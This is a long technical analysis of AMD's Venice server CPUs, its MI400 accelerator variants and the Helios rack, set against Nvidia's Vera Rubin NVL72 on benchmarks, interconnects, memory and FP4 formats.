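AMD promised in June 2025 that Venice would be up to 70% faster than Turin, but didn't name the workloads, as Tom's Hardware's *AMD EPYC Venice boasts 256 cores and bandwidth galore* noted. At the launch, AMD published results for specific tests. Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump* collected them. The table shows the 256-core Epyc 9996's speed relative to the largest Turin, which has 192 cores, and to Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P. SPECrate runs many copies of a set of standard programs at once and measures total throughput. AMD's score for the 9996 was still an estimate.

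| AMD's test | Against Turin | Against the Xeon |
|---|---|---|
| Web server (NGINX) | 1.2× | 2.8× |
| Data preparation and machine learning (TPCx-AI) | 1.7× | 3.4× |
| Similarity search (FAISS) | 1.6× | 2.4× |
| Databases (average of several tests) | 1.6× | 2.7× |
| Replayed agent sessions (average of five types) | 1.5× | 2.5× |
| SPECrate 2017, integer | 1.5× | 2.0× |

Only the machine-learning test reached 70%. Venice has a third more cores than Turin, so a 50% gain is about 13% per core, and in the web-server test each Venice core did less work than a Turin core. The Xeon was a reasonable comparison for someone buying a large server CPU in 2026. It has half as many cores as the 9996 and dates from 2024, but it costs nearly as much ($13,955), and Intel doesn't plan to replace it until 2027.

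The first results from outside AMD were, if anything, better. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 EPYC ‘Venice’ deep dive and benchmarking* reported gains of up to 93% over the previous generation for a server with two 9996s. The tests included compression, rendering, databases, scientific computing and compilation. Like AMD's 70%, the 93% figure is a best case.

In June 2026 AMD said that a rack of Venice servers would have 3.3 times the performance of a rack of servers using Vera, Nvidia's 88-core Arm CPU, with the same 100 kilowatts of power. AMD estimated the performance of both racks rather than measuring it. For Vera, it multiplied its results for Grace, Nvidia's previous CPU, by 1.63, a factor from tests of Vera on the website Phoronix. For Venice, it assumed 1.7 times the speed of Turin, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD fires back at Nvidia*.

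Nvidia then published its own SPECrate 2026 results for Vera, and AMD ran the benchmark on Venice with the same compiler. AMD estimated a score of 2,070 for a server with two 9996s, 2.2 times Vera's 925. If the Vera server also had two processors, as in AMD's other comparisons, Venice used 2.9 times as many cores, so each dense core did about 23% less than a Vera core. The fast 96-core model was about 20% ahead of Vera per core. StorageReview notes that this lead grows to 70% with AMD's own compiler and an older version of the benchmark, which shows how much these comparisons depend on the software. The 96-core chip also beat Vera in Tom's Hardware's November tests.

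AMD's figures for "agents per watt" are less informative, because AMD didn't run any agents to get them. It counted threads instead, according to a footnote in the launch announcement by AMD (2026). By that count, a 256-core Venice limited to 400 watts handles 2.8 times as many agents per watt as Arm's 136-core AGI CPU, which runs one thread per core. But this counts the second thread on each Venice core as equal to the first, while AMD says the second thread adds only 30% to 50%. With that correction, and assuming the two companies' cores are equally fast, Venice handles 1.8 to 2.1 times as many agents per watt.

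### The link between CPU and accelerators

Vera, the CPU in Nvidia's competing rack, has a much faster connection to its accelerators than Venice has. Each Vera connects to two Rubin accelerators over links with a total bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second, according to StorageReview. When both Rubins are busy, each gets 900 gigabytes per second, 3.5 times the 256 gigabytes per second between an MI455X and its Venice host.

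AMD's link probably runs over ordinary PCIe lanes, as George Cozma of Chips and Cheese suggested to StorageReview. Sixteen PCIe 6 lanes carry 128 gigabytes per second each way, which matches AMD's figure of 256 for both directions combined. Ordinary lanes would also explain why any SP7 model fits in a Helios tray without special circuits. Four accelerators would use 64 lanes, leaving the 96-core chip with 64 for drives and network cards and the 256-core chip with only 32.

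The difference would hardly affect most AI work. If a model fits in the accelerators' memory, its parameters cross the host link only once, when the model loads. With the link at full speed, an MI455X could fill its 432 gigabytes of memory in about 3.4 seconds. Traffic between accelerators in Helios doesn't use the host link.

The link matters when an accelerator repeatedly fetches data from the CPU's memory. This happens when a model is too large for the accelerators' own memory, or when an operator moves the working data of paused conversations to cheaper memory. Bringing back 10 gigabytes of that data takes about 78 milliseconds over AMD's link and 22 over Nvidia's. Faster memory in the tray wouldn't help, because the accelerators can read only 512 gigabytes per second over the four links combined, half of what the CPU's ordinary DDR5 supplies.

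AMD's own test shows the same bottleneck. AMD claims that accelerators produce 1.8 times as many tokens per second with a Venice host as with a Turin host. StorageReview traced the figure to a test that streamed a model's parameters from the CPU's memory to the accelerator. On the Turin server, the PCIe 5 link ran at 89% to 95% of its limit while the memory ran below 10%. Doubling the speed of the link therefore nearly doubled the output. The result applies only to models that don't fit in the accelerator.

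The slower host link would also affect programs that read a lot from disk. In Helios, the drives connect to the CPU, so their data has to cross that link, while a Rubin accelerator can read from drives attached to its network card without involving the CPU. However, StorageReview cites SemiAnalysis as saying that Rubin's network cards connect through Vera, so traffic between racks takes up part of Nvidia's faster link. At full load, that traffic uses 200 of the 450 gigabytes per second available each way per accelerator. The remaining 250 is still about twice what an MI455X gets.

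AMD plans a faster link for Verano, at 112 gigabits per second per lane. With 16 lanes per accelerator, the link would carry a total of 448 gigabytes per second across both directions, half of what Nvidia already offers.

### Why agents raised demand for CPUs

A chatbot needs a CPU for little besides hosting the accelerators, so one CPU for every four accelerators is enough. Agents also need CPUs to run their tools and sandboxes. Itdaily reports that AMD divided an agent's work into eight steps and found that most of them run on CPUs. That count doesn't show how long each step takes, but AMD also says that AI data centers have moved from one CPU for every four accelerators to one for every accelerator. Helios still has one for every four, so at the new ratio each four-accelerator tray would need three more CPUs in other servers.

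AMD designed a rack for that purpose, Helion, which holds up to 144 Venice processors and no accelerators. With the 256-core chip, a full rack has 73,728 threads. Madhu Rangarajan, a manager at AMD, told Itdaily that some customers will limit the 600-watt chip to 400 watts in such racks, since cores that often wait for each other lose little from running slower.

In the third quarter of 2026, EPYC sales to cloud companies and to other businesses each more than doubled from a year earlier, faster than AMD's outlook of more than 80% growth, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). Su said that cloud companies had added a lot of EPYC capacity for agents, which she called "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud." OpenAI chose Turin as the host processor for the first systems with its custom accelerator.

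It is hard to tell how much of this growth came from agents, because AMD hasn't published a breakdown and has an interest in linking its CPUs to AI. Sales to ordinary businesses also doubled, with dozens of first-time customers in banking, retail and health care, some of whom were probably just replacing old servers. AMD calculates that 82 servers with the 9996 can do the work of a thousand older Intel servers and use up to 77% less power. AMD has also been taking customers from Intel for years, and its share of server CPU revenue has reached 46%, according to Mercury Research figures cited by StorageReview.

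Venice brought in its first revenue in the quarter, though most of the chips AMD sold were still Turins. Su said early demand was the strongest for any EPYC generation. Server makers have committed to more than 240 Venice models, 20% more than for Turin, and cloud companies plan to start renting out Venice servers in early 2027. Su expects the server business to grow in 2027 but, in Kovar's account of the November call, didn't say by how much. Supply may limit that growth, since buyers were already waiting longer for the top EPYC chips in July.

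## Why are there several MI400 chips?

AMD makes several versions of the MI400 because its customers need different amounts of arithmetic, memory and power, and because a processor made of separate dies is fairly easy to vary. In late 2026 there were four named versions. The MI455X and MI450X go into Helios racks, and the MI430X is for supercomputers. AMD introduced the MI440X at CES for ordinary servers but has hardly mentioned it since. Meta has also ordered a custom version.

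### How AMD makes variants from the same parts

The MI455X is an assembly of compute dies, base dies, I/O dies and memory stacks, so AMD can make a different version by replacing the compute dies and keeping the rest, or by leaving some parts out. If a processor is a single piece of silicon, its designers have to rework the whole piece to get more of one kind of circuit. AMD still has to design and test a new package for each version, but that should cost much less than a new chip.

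In *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*, ServeTheHome expects the MI430X to combine a new compute die with the base dies of the MI455X. That would explain why the two chips have the same memory capacity and bandwidth.

The compute dies are worth changing because circuits for one number format leave less room for circuits for another. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits. An FP64 number has 53 binary digits of precision, so multiplying two of them takes 2,809 one-digit products. The FP4 numbers in AI models have two, so multiplying them takes only four products.

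AMD's earlier accelerators handled both kinds of work. The MI355X reaches 78.6 teraflops in FP64, according to heise online's *Back to basics*. AMD lists only 5 teraflops for the MI455X, about a sixteenth of that. Tom's Hardware's *AMD touts Instinct MI430X, MI440X, and MI455X AI accelerators* explains that AMD can save power and cost by leaving out circuits that a chip's buyers won't use, and that this is the first Instinct family AMD has split this way.

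| | MI455X | MI450X | MI440X | MI430X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Largest AI data centers | Helios racks for smaller workloads | Companies' own data centers | Science and government AI |
| HBM4 memory | 432 GB | 288 GB | Not published | 432 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s | Not published | 23.3 TB/s |
| Peak FP4 | 40.3 petaflops | Same as MI455X | Not published | 9.2 petaflops |
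| Peak FP64 | 5 teraflops | Same as MI455X | Not published | 288 teraflops |
| Installation | Liquid-cooled rack of 72 | Liquid-cooled rack of 72 | Server with eight accelerators | Node with four accelerators |
| Availability | Launched July 2026 | Announced November 2026, no date | No date | 2027 |

AMD's specifications for the MI455X and MI430X don't list power consumption. A Helios rack draws 225 to 245 kilowatts, or 3.1 to 3.4 kilowatts per accelerator, including the CPUs, switches and everything else in the rack. TweakTown's *AMD's confirms Instinct MI400 series AI GPUs drop in 2026* repeated a rumor that the top chip uses 2,300 to 2,500 watts. Seventy-two such chips would use 166 to 180 kilowatts, which is plausible given the rack's total.

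### Why a climate simulation needs FP64

Suppose a simulation tracks a patch of ocean that starts at 288 kelvin (15 °C) and should warm by two degrees over a century. With ten-minute steps, the program has to add an average of 0.00000038 degrees at each of about 5.3 million steps. But 32-bit numbers near 288 are about 0.00003 apart, so the computer rounds each sum back to the old temperature, and the patch is still at exactly 288 kelvin after a hundred years.

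The jumps in FP64 are about 500 million times smaller. Even if every rounding error went in the same direction, the total after a century would be less than a millionth of a degree.

This example is simplified. Temperatures in a real model change by much more than this between day and night, and programmers can avoid some of the trouble by storing only the difference from a starting value. Some parts of climate models run well in 32 bits. But each step of a simulation starts from the results of the last, so programmers have to show that rounding errors stay small over millions of steps, which is usually easy with FP64.

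A chatbot tolerates rounding much better. A language model chooses the next word by scoring every candidate. If "Paris" gets 9.13 and "Lyon" gets 4.87, a common FP8 format rounds them to 9 and 5, and "Paris" still wins. The next step starts from the chosen word rather than from the rounded scores. Rounding can change the choice when two scores are nearly equal, but then both words were usually reasonable.

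Software can also imitate FP64 on a low-precision chip by splitting each number into several short pieces, multiplying them and adding up the results. AMD's researchers studied 47 workload configurations from 11 scientific applications and benchmarks to see where this helps. They found that it speeds up some operations on dense matrices (large tables of numbers with few zeros) but puts more load on memory, and that the core physics and engineering programs still need FP64 hardware, as Peddie reports. AMD has an interest in this conclusion because it sells such hardware, but the reasoning is sound for programs that spend most of their time moving data rather than multiplying matrices.

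### The MI430X and its supercomputers

The MI430X has 58 times the peak FP64 rate of the MI455X but less than a quarter of its FP4 rate. It is slightly slower in FP4 than the MI355X of 2025, so it would be a poor choice for training a large language model. It should do better at inference for a few users at a time, where its memory bandwidth matters more.

AMD is aiming the chip at national laboratories and at "sovereign AI", AI systems that a government wants to run on computers it controls. Gergs and Belkhit (2026), in *Advancing AI 2026*, note that these buyers have different purchasing priorities from AI labs and cloud companies. They also warn that splitting the family could just add complexity if customers don't fall neatly into these groups. A laboratory that wants to both run simulations and train large models would struggle to choose, because neither chip is fast at both.

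AMD also connects the MI430X differently. *AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI* (Peddie, 2026) describes a node with one Venice CPU and four accelerators, each linked to the other three without a switch. An accelerator can send 384 gigabytes per second over these links, about a fifth of what an MI455X can send inside a Helios rack.

The direct links suit many simulations. In a model of the ocean or atmosphere, for example, each accelerator typically calculates one region and, after every step, exchanges only the values along the region's edges. These messages are small, so a short delay matters more than high bandwidth. But the direct links connect only four accelerators, which have 1.7 terabytes of memory in total. An AI model that needs more memory has to be spread over several nodes and use the slower network between them.

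The new MI430X node also lacks a convenience of AMD's earlier supercomputer chip, the MI300A, which combined CPU and accelerator cores in one package. The node's CPU is a separate chip, but AMD says programmers can still apply what they learned about sharing memory on the MI300A.

AMD projects that the MI430X will be 3.96 to 5.57 times as fast as the MI300A on four scientific benchmarks. AMD measured the MI300A's performance but estimated the MI430X's from engineering models and preliminary targets for the silicon. One benchmark, HPL, solves a huge system of equations and is used to rank the world's supercomputers. According to Peddie, AMD's projection for HPL is about 66% of the theoretical peak, or roughly 190 teraflops per accelerator.

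When AMD had promised only "more than 200" teraflops per accelerator, heise online calculated that 5,000 accelerators would be enough for an exascale computer, which reaches one exaflop in FP64. At 288 teraflops each, about 3,500 would be enough, but at the projected HPL speed the computer would need nearly 5,300.

Four supercomputers are due to use the MI430X:

| System | Location | What is known |
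|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, United States | HPE Cray GX5000 with Venice CPUs, planned for 2028 |
| Alice Recoque | France | BullSequana XH3500, planned as the country's first exascale system |
| Herder | HLRS, a computing center in Germany | Venice CPUs |
| LUMI-AI | Finland | Contract for €387.8 million, signed August 31, 2026 |

AMD expects Discovery to become the US Department of Energy's next flagship computer, for work in energy, biology, materials, manufacturing and national security. It will combine simulation with training and running AI models, the mix AMD designed the chip for. Peddie's *AMD gets closer to revealing the MI430X GPU* identifies the HPE and Bull computer lines used for Discovery and Alice Recoque. Digital Citizen's *AMD MI430X targets 200 TFLOPs of FP64 performance for future supercomputers* gives the 2028 date.

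The LUMI-AI contract gives the only public price connected with the chip. That price includes delivery, installation and maintenance, and the contract doesn't state the number of accelerators, so the price of each one can't be calculated. AMD says the MI430X will be available in 2027, and TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built* puts the first shipments early that year.

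### What happened to the MI440X

Many companies want to keep their data on site but lack a data center built for a rack like Helios. At CES, AMD offered them a standard server with one Venice CPU and eight MI440X accelerators, for training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and inference. Tom's Hardware reported that the server would work with a data center's existing power and cooling. Eight chips at the MI455X's rumored power would draw up to 20 kilowatts, so the MI440X presumably has a much lower power limit.

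AMD has not published the MI440X's memory capacity, speed, power, price or release date. In February 2026, The Next Platform's *AMD Says “Helios” Racks And MI400 Series GPUs On Track* listed the chip as only "possibly" part of the MI400 family. When AMD launched the series in July, it named only the MI455X and MI430X, though the analyst firm NAND Research still counted the MI440X as a third product that month. AMD hasn't announced a cancellation, but it has probably dropped or postponed the chip.

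At the July event, AMD instead offered the MI350P for existing data centers. This plug-in card from the previous generation has 144 gigabytes of memory, half as much as the MI355X. In a footnote, AMD estimated that a server with eight of the cards would cost about $327,000. Companies can therefore put AMD accelerators in ordinary servers, but without the faster arithmetic and HBM4 memory of the MI400 generation.

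### The MI450X and the supply of memory

The MI450X, which AMD announced on November 12, 2026, has eight stacks of memory, while the MI455X has 12. A full Helios rack of MI450X chips holds 20.7 terabytes of memory instead of 31.1, with the same arithmetic speed and network links.

An accelerator with a third less memory can lose more than a third of its capacity to serve users at once. Suppose a model's parameters take up 150 gigabytes on each accelerator. An MI455X then has 282 gigabytes left for conversations' working data, and an MI450X has 138. The MI450X can hold only about half as many conversations of the same length, even though it calculates just as fast. This may not matter for a service with short conversations.

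AMD says it offers the MI450X to give customers a choice. According to ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (2026), AMD says customers whose work fits in the chip's smaller memory can reach their speed targets at a lower operating cost. Peddie also expects the chip to be cheaper to buy, but AMD hasn't published a price.

The shortage of memory chips is probably a second reason, although AMD hasn't said so. Two MI455X accelerators use 24 memory stacks, enough for three MI450X accelerators. If memory limits its output, AMD can therefore sell more accelerators by making the MI450X.

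However, the MI450X needs faster stacks. Each data wire has to carry about 11.4 gigabits per second, rather than 7.6, for eight stacks to deliver the same 23.3 terabytes per second as 12. Nvidia's Rubin accelerator needs only 10.7 gigabits per second, and Shan and colleagues say memory makers had to rework their HBM4 to reach that speed. AMD therefore needs fewer stacks for each MI450X but has to compete with Nvidia for the best ones, so the cost may fall by less than the amount of memory.

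### Meta's half-size version

Meta's custom chip has four compute dies and six memory stacks, so it is probably one of the MI455X's two base dies with everything attached to it. Shan and colleagues say each stack has eight layers of memory rather than 12. If each layer holds as much as in the MI455X, the chip has 144 gigabytes, a third of the MI455X's capacity.

Meta wants the half-size accelerator for recommendation systems, which look up large amounts of stored information about users and posts. CPUs do much of that work, and halving the accelerator doubles the CPU power available relative to the accelerator's speed. Nvidia made a special version of an earlier rack for Meta with the same aim.

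The half-size chip is badly suited to large language models. According to Shan and colleagues, Meta's recommendation teams chose it before Meta formed TBD Lab, the group that develops its most advanced models. They say TBD Lab has no interest in the chip and will prefer Nvidia's Rubin, which would reduce AMD's sales to Meta. They want AMD to persuade Meta to take the full MI455X, which they consider competitive. Their forecast depends on Meta keeping its original order, which they think Meta may still change.

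### What "MI450" means

Until November 2026, "MI450" was a loose name for the whole generation or for its main chip. HotHardware's *AMD Instinct MI450 Is Coming In 2026 To Challenge NVIDIA's Vera Rubin* used it for the generation, although AMD presented the products as the MI455X and MI430X. The rumors about power called the top chip the "MI450X". Gergs and Belkhit wrote in July that Oracle would install 50,000 "MI450" accelerators starting in the third quarter of 2026. They almost certainly meant the MI455X, since AMD hadn't yet announced the MI450X.

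The MI450X is now a separate product with 288 gigabytes of memory, so older articles that give an "MI450" 432 gigabytes are describing the MI455X. "MI455" without the X is usually shorthand for the same chip, but Shan and colleagues call Meta's version a "half MI455". If Meta orders a given number of "MI455" accelerators, they may therefore provide only half as much computing power as the same number elsewhere.

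## How does Helios compare with Nvidia's Vera Rubin on paper?

On paper, Helios has more memory and more bandwidth than its main competitor, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. Both companies can claim the lead in computing power, because AMD's peak FP4 figure is 15% above Nvidia's training figure but 19% below its inference figure.

Nvidia introduced Vera Rubin at CES on the day of Su's keynote. Boyle's *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD Sets the Stage for Rubin-Based Systems* describes it as six new chips that together form one supercomputer. The NVL72 rack holds 72 Rubin accelerators and 36 Vera CPUs. Each Rubin has two large compute dies and eight stacks of HBM4. The accelerators communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's own scale-up network, through 36 Nvidia-designed switch chips.

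### The two racks side by side

The Nvidia speeds and memory sizes below are Nvidia's current figures, which differ from those it gave at CES. The scale-up and scale-out figures count traffic in both directions.

| | AMD Helios | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Helios compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP4, dense | 2.90 exaflops | 2.52 exaflops | 15% more |
| Peak FP4, sparse | None listed | 3.60 exaflops | 19% less (AMD's dense figure) |
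| Peak FP8, dense | 1.45 exaflops | 1.26 exaflops | 15% more |
| HBM4 memory | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB | 50% more |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,678 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s | 20% more |
| Scale-up bandwidth | 259 TB/s | 216 TB/s | 20% more |
| Scale-out bandwidth | 43.2 TB/s with three NICs per accelerator, 28.8 with two | 32.4 TB/s | 33% more or 11% less |
| CPU memory | 18 TB in the reference design | Up to 54 TB | 67% less |
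| Power | 225–245 kW | No maximum listed | |
| Cabinet | Double width | Single width | |
| Weight | Nearly 7,000 pounds | Not listed | |
| Price | $5–5.5 million (estimate) | $9.1 million (estimate) | |

The two prices are hard to compare. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* attributes the $9.1 million to the research firm Bernstein, which expected HBM4 prices to triple to $53 per gigabyte. At that price, the HBM4 in a Helios rack would cost about $1.65 million, nearly a third of the rack's estimated price. The Helios estimate may therefore assume cheaper memory, and the real price difference could be much smaller than $4 million.

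Power draw is also uncertain. In its Helios brochure, AMD (2026) gives the MI455X a maximum of 2,500 watts, the top of the range in earlier rumors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reported 2,300 watts for Rubin, before Nvidia settled the final specifications. If both figures are right, the 72 accelerators draw up to 180 kilowatts in Helios and 166 kilowatts in the NVL72, not counting the rest of the rack.

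Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt data center can hold 40,000 Rubins, or 2.5 kilowatts for each. If every Rubin draws 2,300 watts, that leaves only 200 watts per accelerator for CPUs, switches and everything else, so Nvidia is probably assuming that the Rubins rarely all run at full power. At 225 to 245 kilowatts per rack, the same data center could hold 29,000 to 32,000 Helios accelerators, but this estimate doesn't allow for some of them running below full power.

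Nvidia does better for a given amount of floor space, because two NVL72 racks are roughly as wide as one Helios and beat it on every listed measure of computing, memory and bandwidth. This matters to an operator with a small building and plenty of power, but most large AI data centers are more likely to run short of power than space.

### Nvidia's lower bandwidth figures

At CES, Nvidia listed each Rubin GPU at 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth. In late October 2026 it lowered these figures to 19.2 and 3. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported that Nvidia made the change quietly, by editing the specification sheet. According to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026), Nvidia said the old figures were preliminary design targets and the new ones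 are what the system sustains in volume production. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reported that the NVL72's memory capacity and peak computing speed stayed the same.

The memory chips probably account for the cut in memory bandwidth. Nvidia had asked for HBM4 well above the standard speed to catch up with AMD, and SemiAnalysis predicted that the first Rubins would reach only about 20 terabytes per second because memory makers were struggling. Shan and colleagues thought in July that the makers had solved the problem, but the October figures suggest that they had solved only part of it. Rubin's eight stacks have 16,384 data wires in total, so each wire must carry about 9.4 gigabits per second to reach the new bandwidth, down from 10.7.

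The cut also makes AMD's plan for the MI450X look more ambitious. That chip needs 11.4 gigabits per second on each wire, which is 21% more than Nvidia now specifies and also more than the target Nvidia gave up. AMD's bandwidth figure therefore deserves some caution until the chip ships.

Nvidia's changes have left AMD's marketing out of date, and it now mostly understates Helios's advantage. In July, AMD claimed 6% more memory bandwidth than the NVL72, and the two racks had equal scale-up bandwidth. Helios now leads by about 20% in both.

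AMD's claimed 50% lead in scale-out bandwidth has shrunk to 33% because Nvidia raised its figure from 28.8 to 32.4 terabytes per second. But Nvidia may just be counting more hardware. The extra 3.6 terabytes per second is exactly what 18 BlueField-4 cards, one in each compute tray, would add at 800 gigabits per second each way. BlueField-4 connects the tray to users and storage, as Salina does in Helios, and AMD doesn't include Salina in its 43 terabytes per second. Without the BlueField-4 cards in Nvidia's total, Helios still has 50% more scale-out bandwidth if it uses three NICs per accelerator, but the racks are equal if it uses two, which is more likely.

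### Why both companies can claim the lead in computing

Nvidia lists two peak FP4 figures for one Rubin GPU, 35 petaflops for training and 50 for inference. AMD lists 40.26 petaflops for the MI455X. That is 15% higher than Nvidia's training figure, which is the lead AMD gives in its brochure, but Nvidia's inference figure is 24% higher than AMD's.

Nvidia's 35 petaflops is a dense peak, and its 50 petaflops is a sparse one. A dense peak counts only the multiplications the chip carries out, while a sparse peak also counts some it can skip, such as multiplications by zero, which can't affect the result. In a technical article on the platform, Nvidia attributes the 50 petaflops to "adaptive compression" in Rubin's Transformer Engine, the circuits and software that manage low-precision arithmetic, and says the method preserves accuracy. When Nvidia introduced the chip, it gave little detail on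 how much this would help with real models. chuanli11 (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72*, noted the lack of an official breakdown and guessed that, without special tuning, most programs would run only 1.5 to 2 times as fast as on Nvidia's previous rack. Nvidia claimed up to five times for inference.

If all of the gain comes from skipping work, Rubin has to skip 30% of the multiplications to reach 50 petaflops and 13% to match the MI455X. Whether Rubin is faster than the MI455X at inference arithmetic therefore depends on how much of a given model's work it can skip without making the answers worse.

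AMD's comparison is right for training, because Nvidia itself uses the dense figure there. For inference, 50 petaflops is a best case, and 35 is a fair guess for a model that doesn't compress at all. Burke (2026), in *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72*, expected the two companies to argue about this for the next year without addressing each other's points. The dispute matters less than the large numbers suggest, because memory often limits inference speed more than arithmetic does.

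The same thing happens with higher-precision formats. In FP16, AMD leads by 26%. In FP32, the MI455X reaches 315 teraflops and Rubin 130, but Nvidia also advertises 400 for matrix work, which Rubin reaches by emulating FP32 with several low-precision multiplications. In FP64, Rubin reaches 33 teraflops, or 200 with the same kind of emulation, and the MI455X reaches 5. AMD would direct buyers who need FP64 to the MI430X instead.

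Shan and colleagues consider AMD's 15% lead modest for a package with so much more silicon, and attribute this to Nvidia's better-designed arithmetic units. But Rubin has slightly more transistors, 336 billion to the MI455X's 320 billion. AMD's larger silicon area costs money, but the MI455X reaches its higher dense peak with fewer transistors.

### MXFP4 and NVFP4

AMD quotes its peak FP4 performance for the MXFP4 format, while Nvidia uses its own NVFP4 format. Both formats store each number in four bits, as a sign and one of eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. They differ in the scales that multiply these sizes.

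MXFP4 gives each block of 32 numbers a shared scale, which must be a power of two. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and stores each block's scale as an FP8 number, which can fall between powers of two. NVFP4 also applies a single 32-bit scale to the whole table of numbers.

Suppose the largest number in a block is 10. MXFP4 would normally use a scale of 2, which makes the two largest available values 8 and 12. Rounding 10 to either one gives an error of 20%. NVFP4 can use a scale of 1.625, which makes the largest value 9.75 and reduces the error to 2.5%.

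Smaller blocks also mean that an unusually large number affects fewer others. If one number in a block is 96, both formats need a scale of about 16. The smallest size above zero is then 8, so any number below 4 rounds to zero. This can happen to all 31 other numbers in an MXFP4 block, but to only 15 others in an NVFP4 block. NVFP4's better accuracy takes more memory. Including the block scales, it uses 4.5 bits per number, 6% more than MXFP4's 4.25.

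The effect on a real model depends on the model and on how carefully its developers converted it. If MXFP4 makes the answers noticeably worse, they can keep the most sensitive parts in FP8, which the MI455X runs at half the speed of MXFP4. If Rubin could run the entire model in NVFP4 at its dense peak, the MI455X would lose its 15% lead once 15% of the arithmetic had to run in FP8.

Shan and colleagues, however, found support for NVFP4 in AMD's software for the MI455X, including a finished program for multiplying matrices in the format. The MI355X could use only MXFP4. NVFP4 support makes the MI455X more useful because developers increasingly publish their four-bit models in that format. If the chip runs NVFP4 as fast as MXFP4, the objection to AMD's peak no longer applies, but AMD's brochure doesn't state the NVFP4 speed.

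The MI455X can also use a third kind of scale. Since a scale is never negative, this one uses the sign bit to extend the range. The smallest possible scale becomes 256 times smaller, which may make NVFP4's extra 32-bit scale unnecessary.

Rubin can reduce memory traffic by reading model parameters as three-bit codes and looking up each code's value in a small table. This saves a quarter of the traffic compared with four-bit parameters, enough to offset AMD's lead in memory bandwidth when the chip is reading parameters. But three bits can distinguish only eight values, and many models may not tolerate that.

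### What the extra memory buys

One case in Nvidia's performance projections is a model with two trillion parameters and 400,000 tokens of context per user. At four bits per parameter plus NVFP4's block scales, the model takes up 1,125 gigabytes. The working data per token varies a lot between models, but at an assumed 100 kilobytes, each conversation needs 40 gigabytes.

The table shows how many of these conversations fit in memory alongside one copy of the model. It doesn't account for the memory that programs and temporary results take up.

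| Accelerators sharing one copy | Room left, MI455X | Room left, Rubin | Conversations, MI455X | Conversations, Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 603 GB | 27 GB | 15 | 0 |
| 8 | 2,331 GB | 1,179 GB | 58 | 29 |
| 72 | 29,979 GB | 19,611 GB | 749 | 490 |

AMD's advantage is greatest when few accelerators share a copy of the model, because the parameters then fill most of the memory. Four Rubins can hold the model but have no room left for even one conversation. Across a whole rack, the parameters take up only about 5% of Rubin's memory, and AMD's advantage falls to 53%, close to the difference in memory capacity. The last row is the most relevant for the largest services, because both companies built these racks to spread large models over many accelerators.

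Helios can hold 53% more conversations than the NVL72, but it produces only 24% more text in total when the memory of both is full. An accelerator normally has to reread a conversation's working data for each new token. With full memory, this limits each conversation to about 54 tokens per second on Helios, compared with 67 on the NVL72, so each Helios user waits longer.

The extra room is most useful when many conversations are paused, such as when an agent is waiting for a program to finish. Their working data can stay in the HBM4 without using any bandwidth. Nvidia's rack can instead move paused conversations to the Vera CPUs' memory, which is large and has a much faster link to the accelerators than Venice's memory does. Helios customers can get more CPU memory than the NVL72 offers, since StorageReview says a compute tray can hold up to 4 terabytes, or 72 terabytes per rack, but its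 link to the accelerators is still slower.

### Open standards or one designer

AMD promotes Helios partly on its use of open standards, which it says let customers keep their options from one generation to the next without depending on one company's network. The cabinet, the network protocols and the MXFP4 format all follow published standards, and AMD develops ROCm in the open. StorageReview describes Helios as a blueprint that a large cloud company can adapt. Such a company can choose its own CPUs and NICs and replace the switches' operating system, which is based on open-source software.

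According to Shan and colleagues, Meta's version of the Helios rack will have six smaller Ethernet switches from the Minipack line instead of AMD's 12, with the power supplies in a separate cabinet.

Burke considers this flexibility a more durable advantage than any lead in specifications, which the next generation of chips can erase within a year. A buyer planning several generations of very large data centers could replace the switches, the NICs and eventually the accelerators while keeping the rack design. (Burke's employer, Futurum, does paid work for many technology companies, including some it writes about.) But Burke says the advantage depends on other companies making parts for the rack. For now, the choice is narrow because the switch chips come only from Broadcom and the accelerators and CPUs only from AMD.

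Nvidia argues for designing all the parts together because a weak point anywhere in the rack leaves expensive accelerators idle. For example, it sized its switch chip so that the capacity divides evenly among 72 accelerators, while AMD had to use a chip that leaves some lanes unused. Nvidia also spreads the traffic over nine switch trays, so losing one removes about a ninth of the scale-up bandwidth, compared with a sixth in Helios. AMD replies that Helios has fewer parts and cables that can fail, because it uses 12 switch chips, a third as many as Nvidia.

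Nvidia's CPUs and accelerators can also share a power budget, so the accelerators get more when the CPU needs less. But Vera comes in one fixed configuration, and buyers can't choose a different CPU or scale-up network for this rack.

Nvidia's rack is partly open, however. Nvidia describes its MGX rack design as open source and says hundreds of partners in more than 350 factories help build Vera Rubin systems. Buyers can therefore choose among many manufacturers for either rack, but Nvidia keeps the scale-up network and the chips attached to it proprietary.

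AMD's approach is most useful to companies with their own hardware engineers, which are also the main customers for Helios. StorageReview expects businesses that want a finished system to stay with Nvidia for now. One reason is the card that connects each tray to the ordinary data-center network. Engineers can reprogram AMD's card, Salina, to handle new network protocols, but they need P4, a specialized language that few developers know. Nvidia's BlueField-4 is twice as fast, and developers can program it in C and C++ and use ready-made services.

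## How much of the promised speed can customers get?

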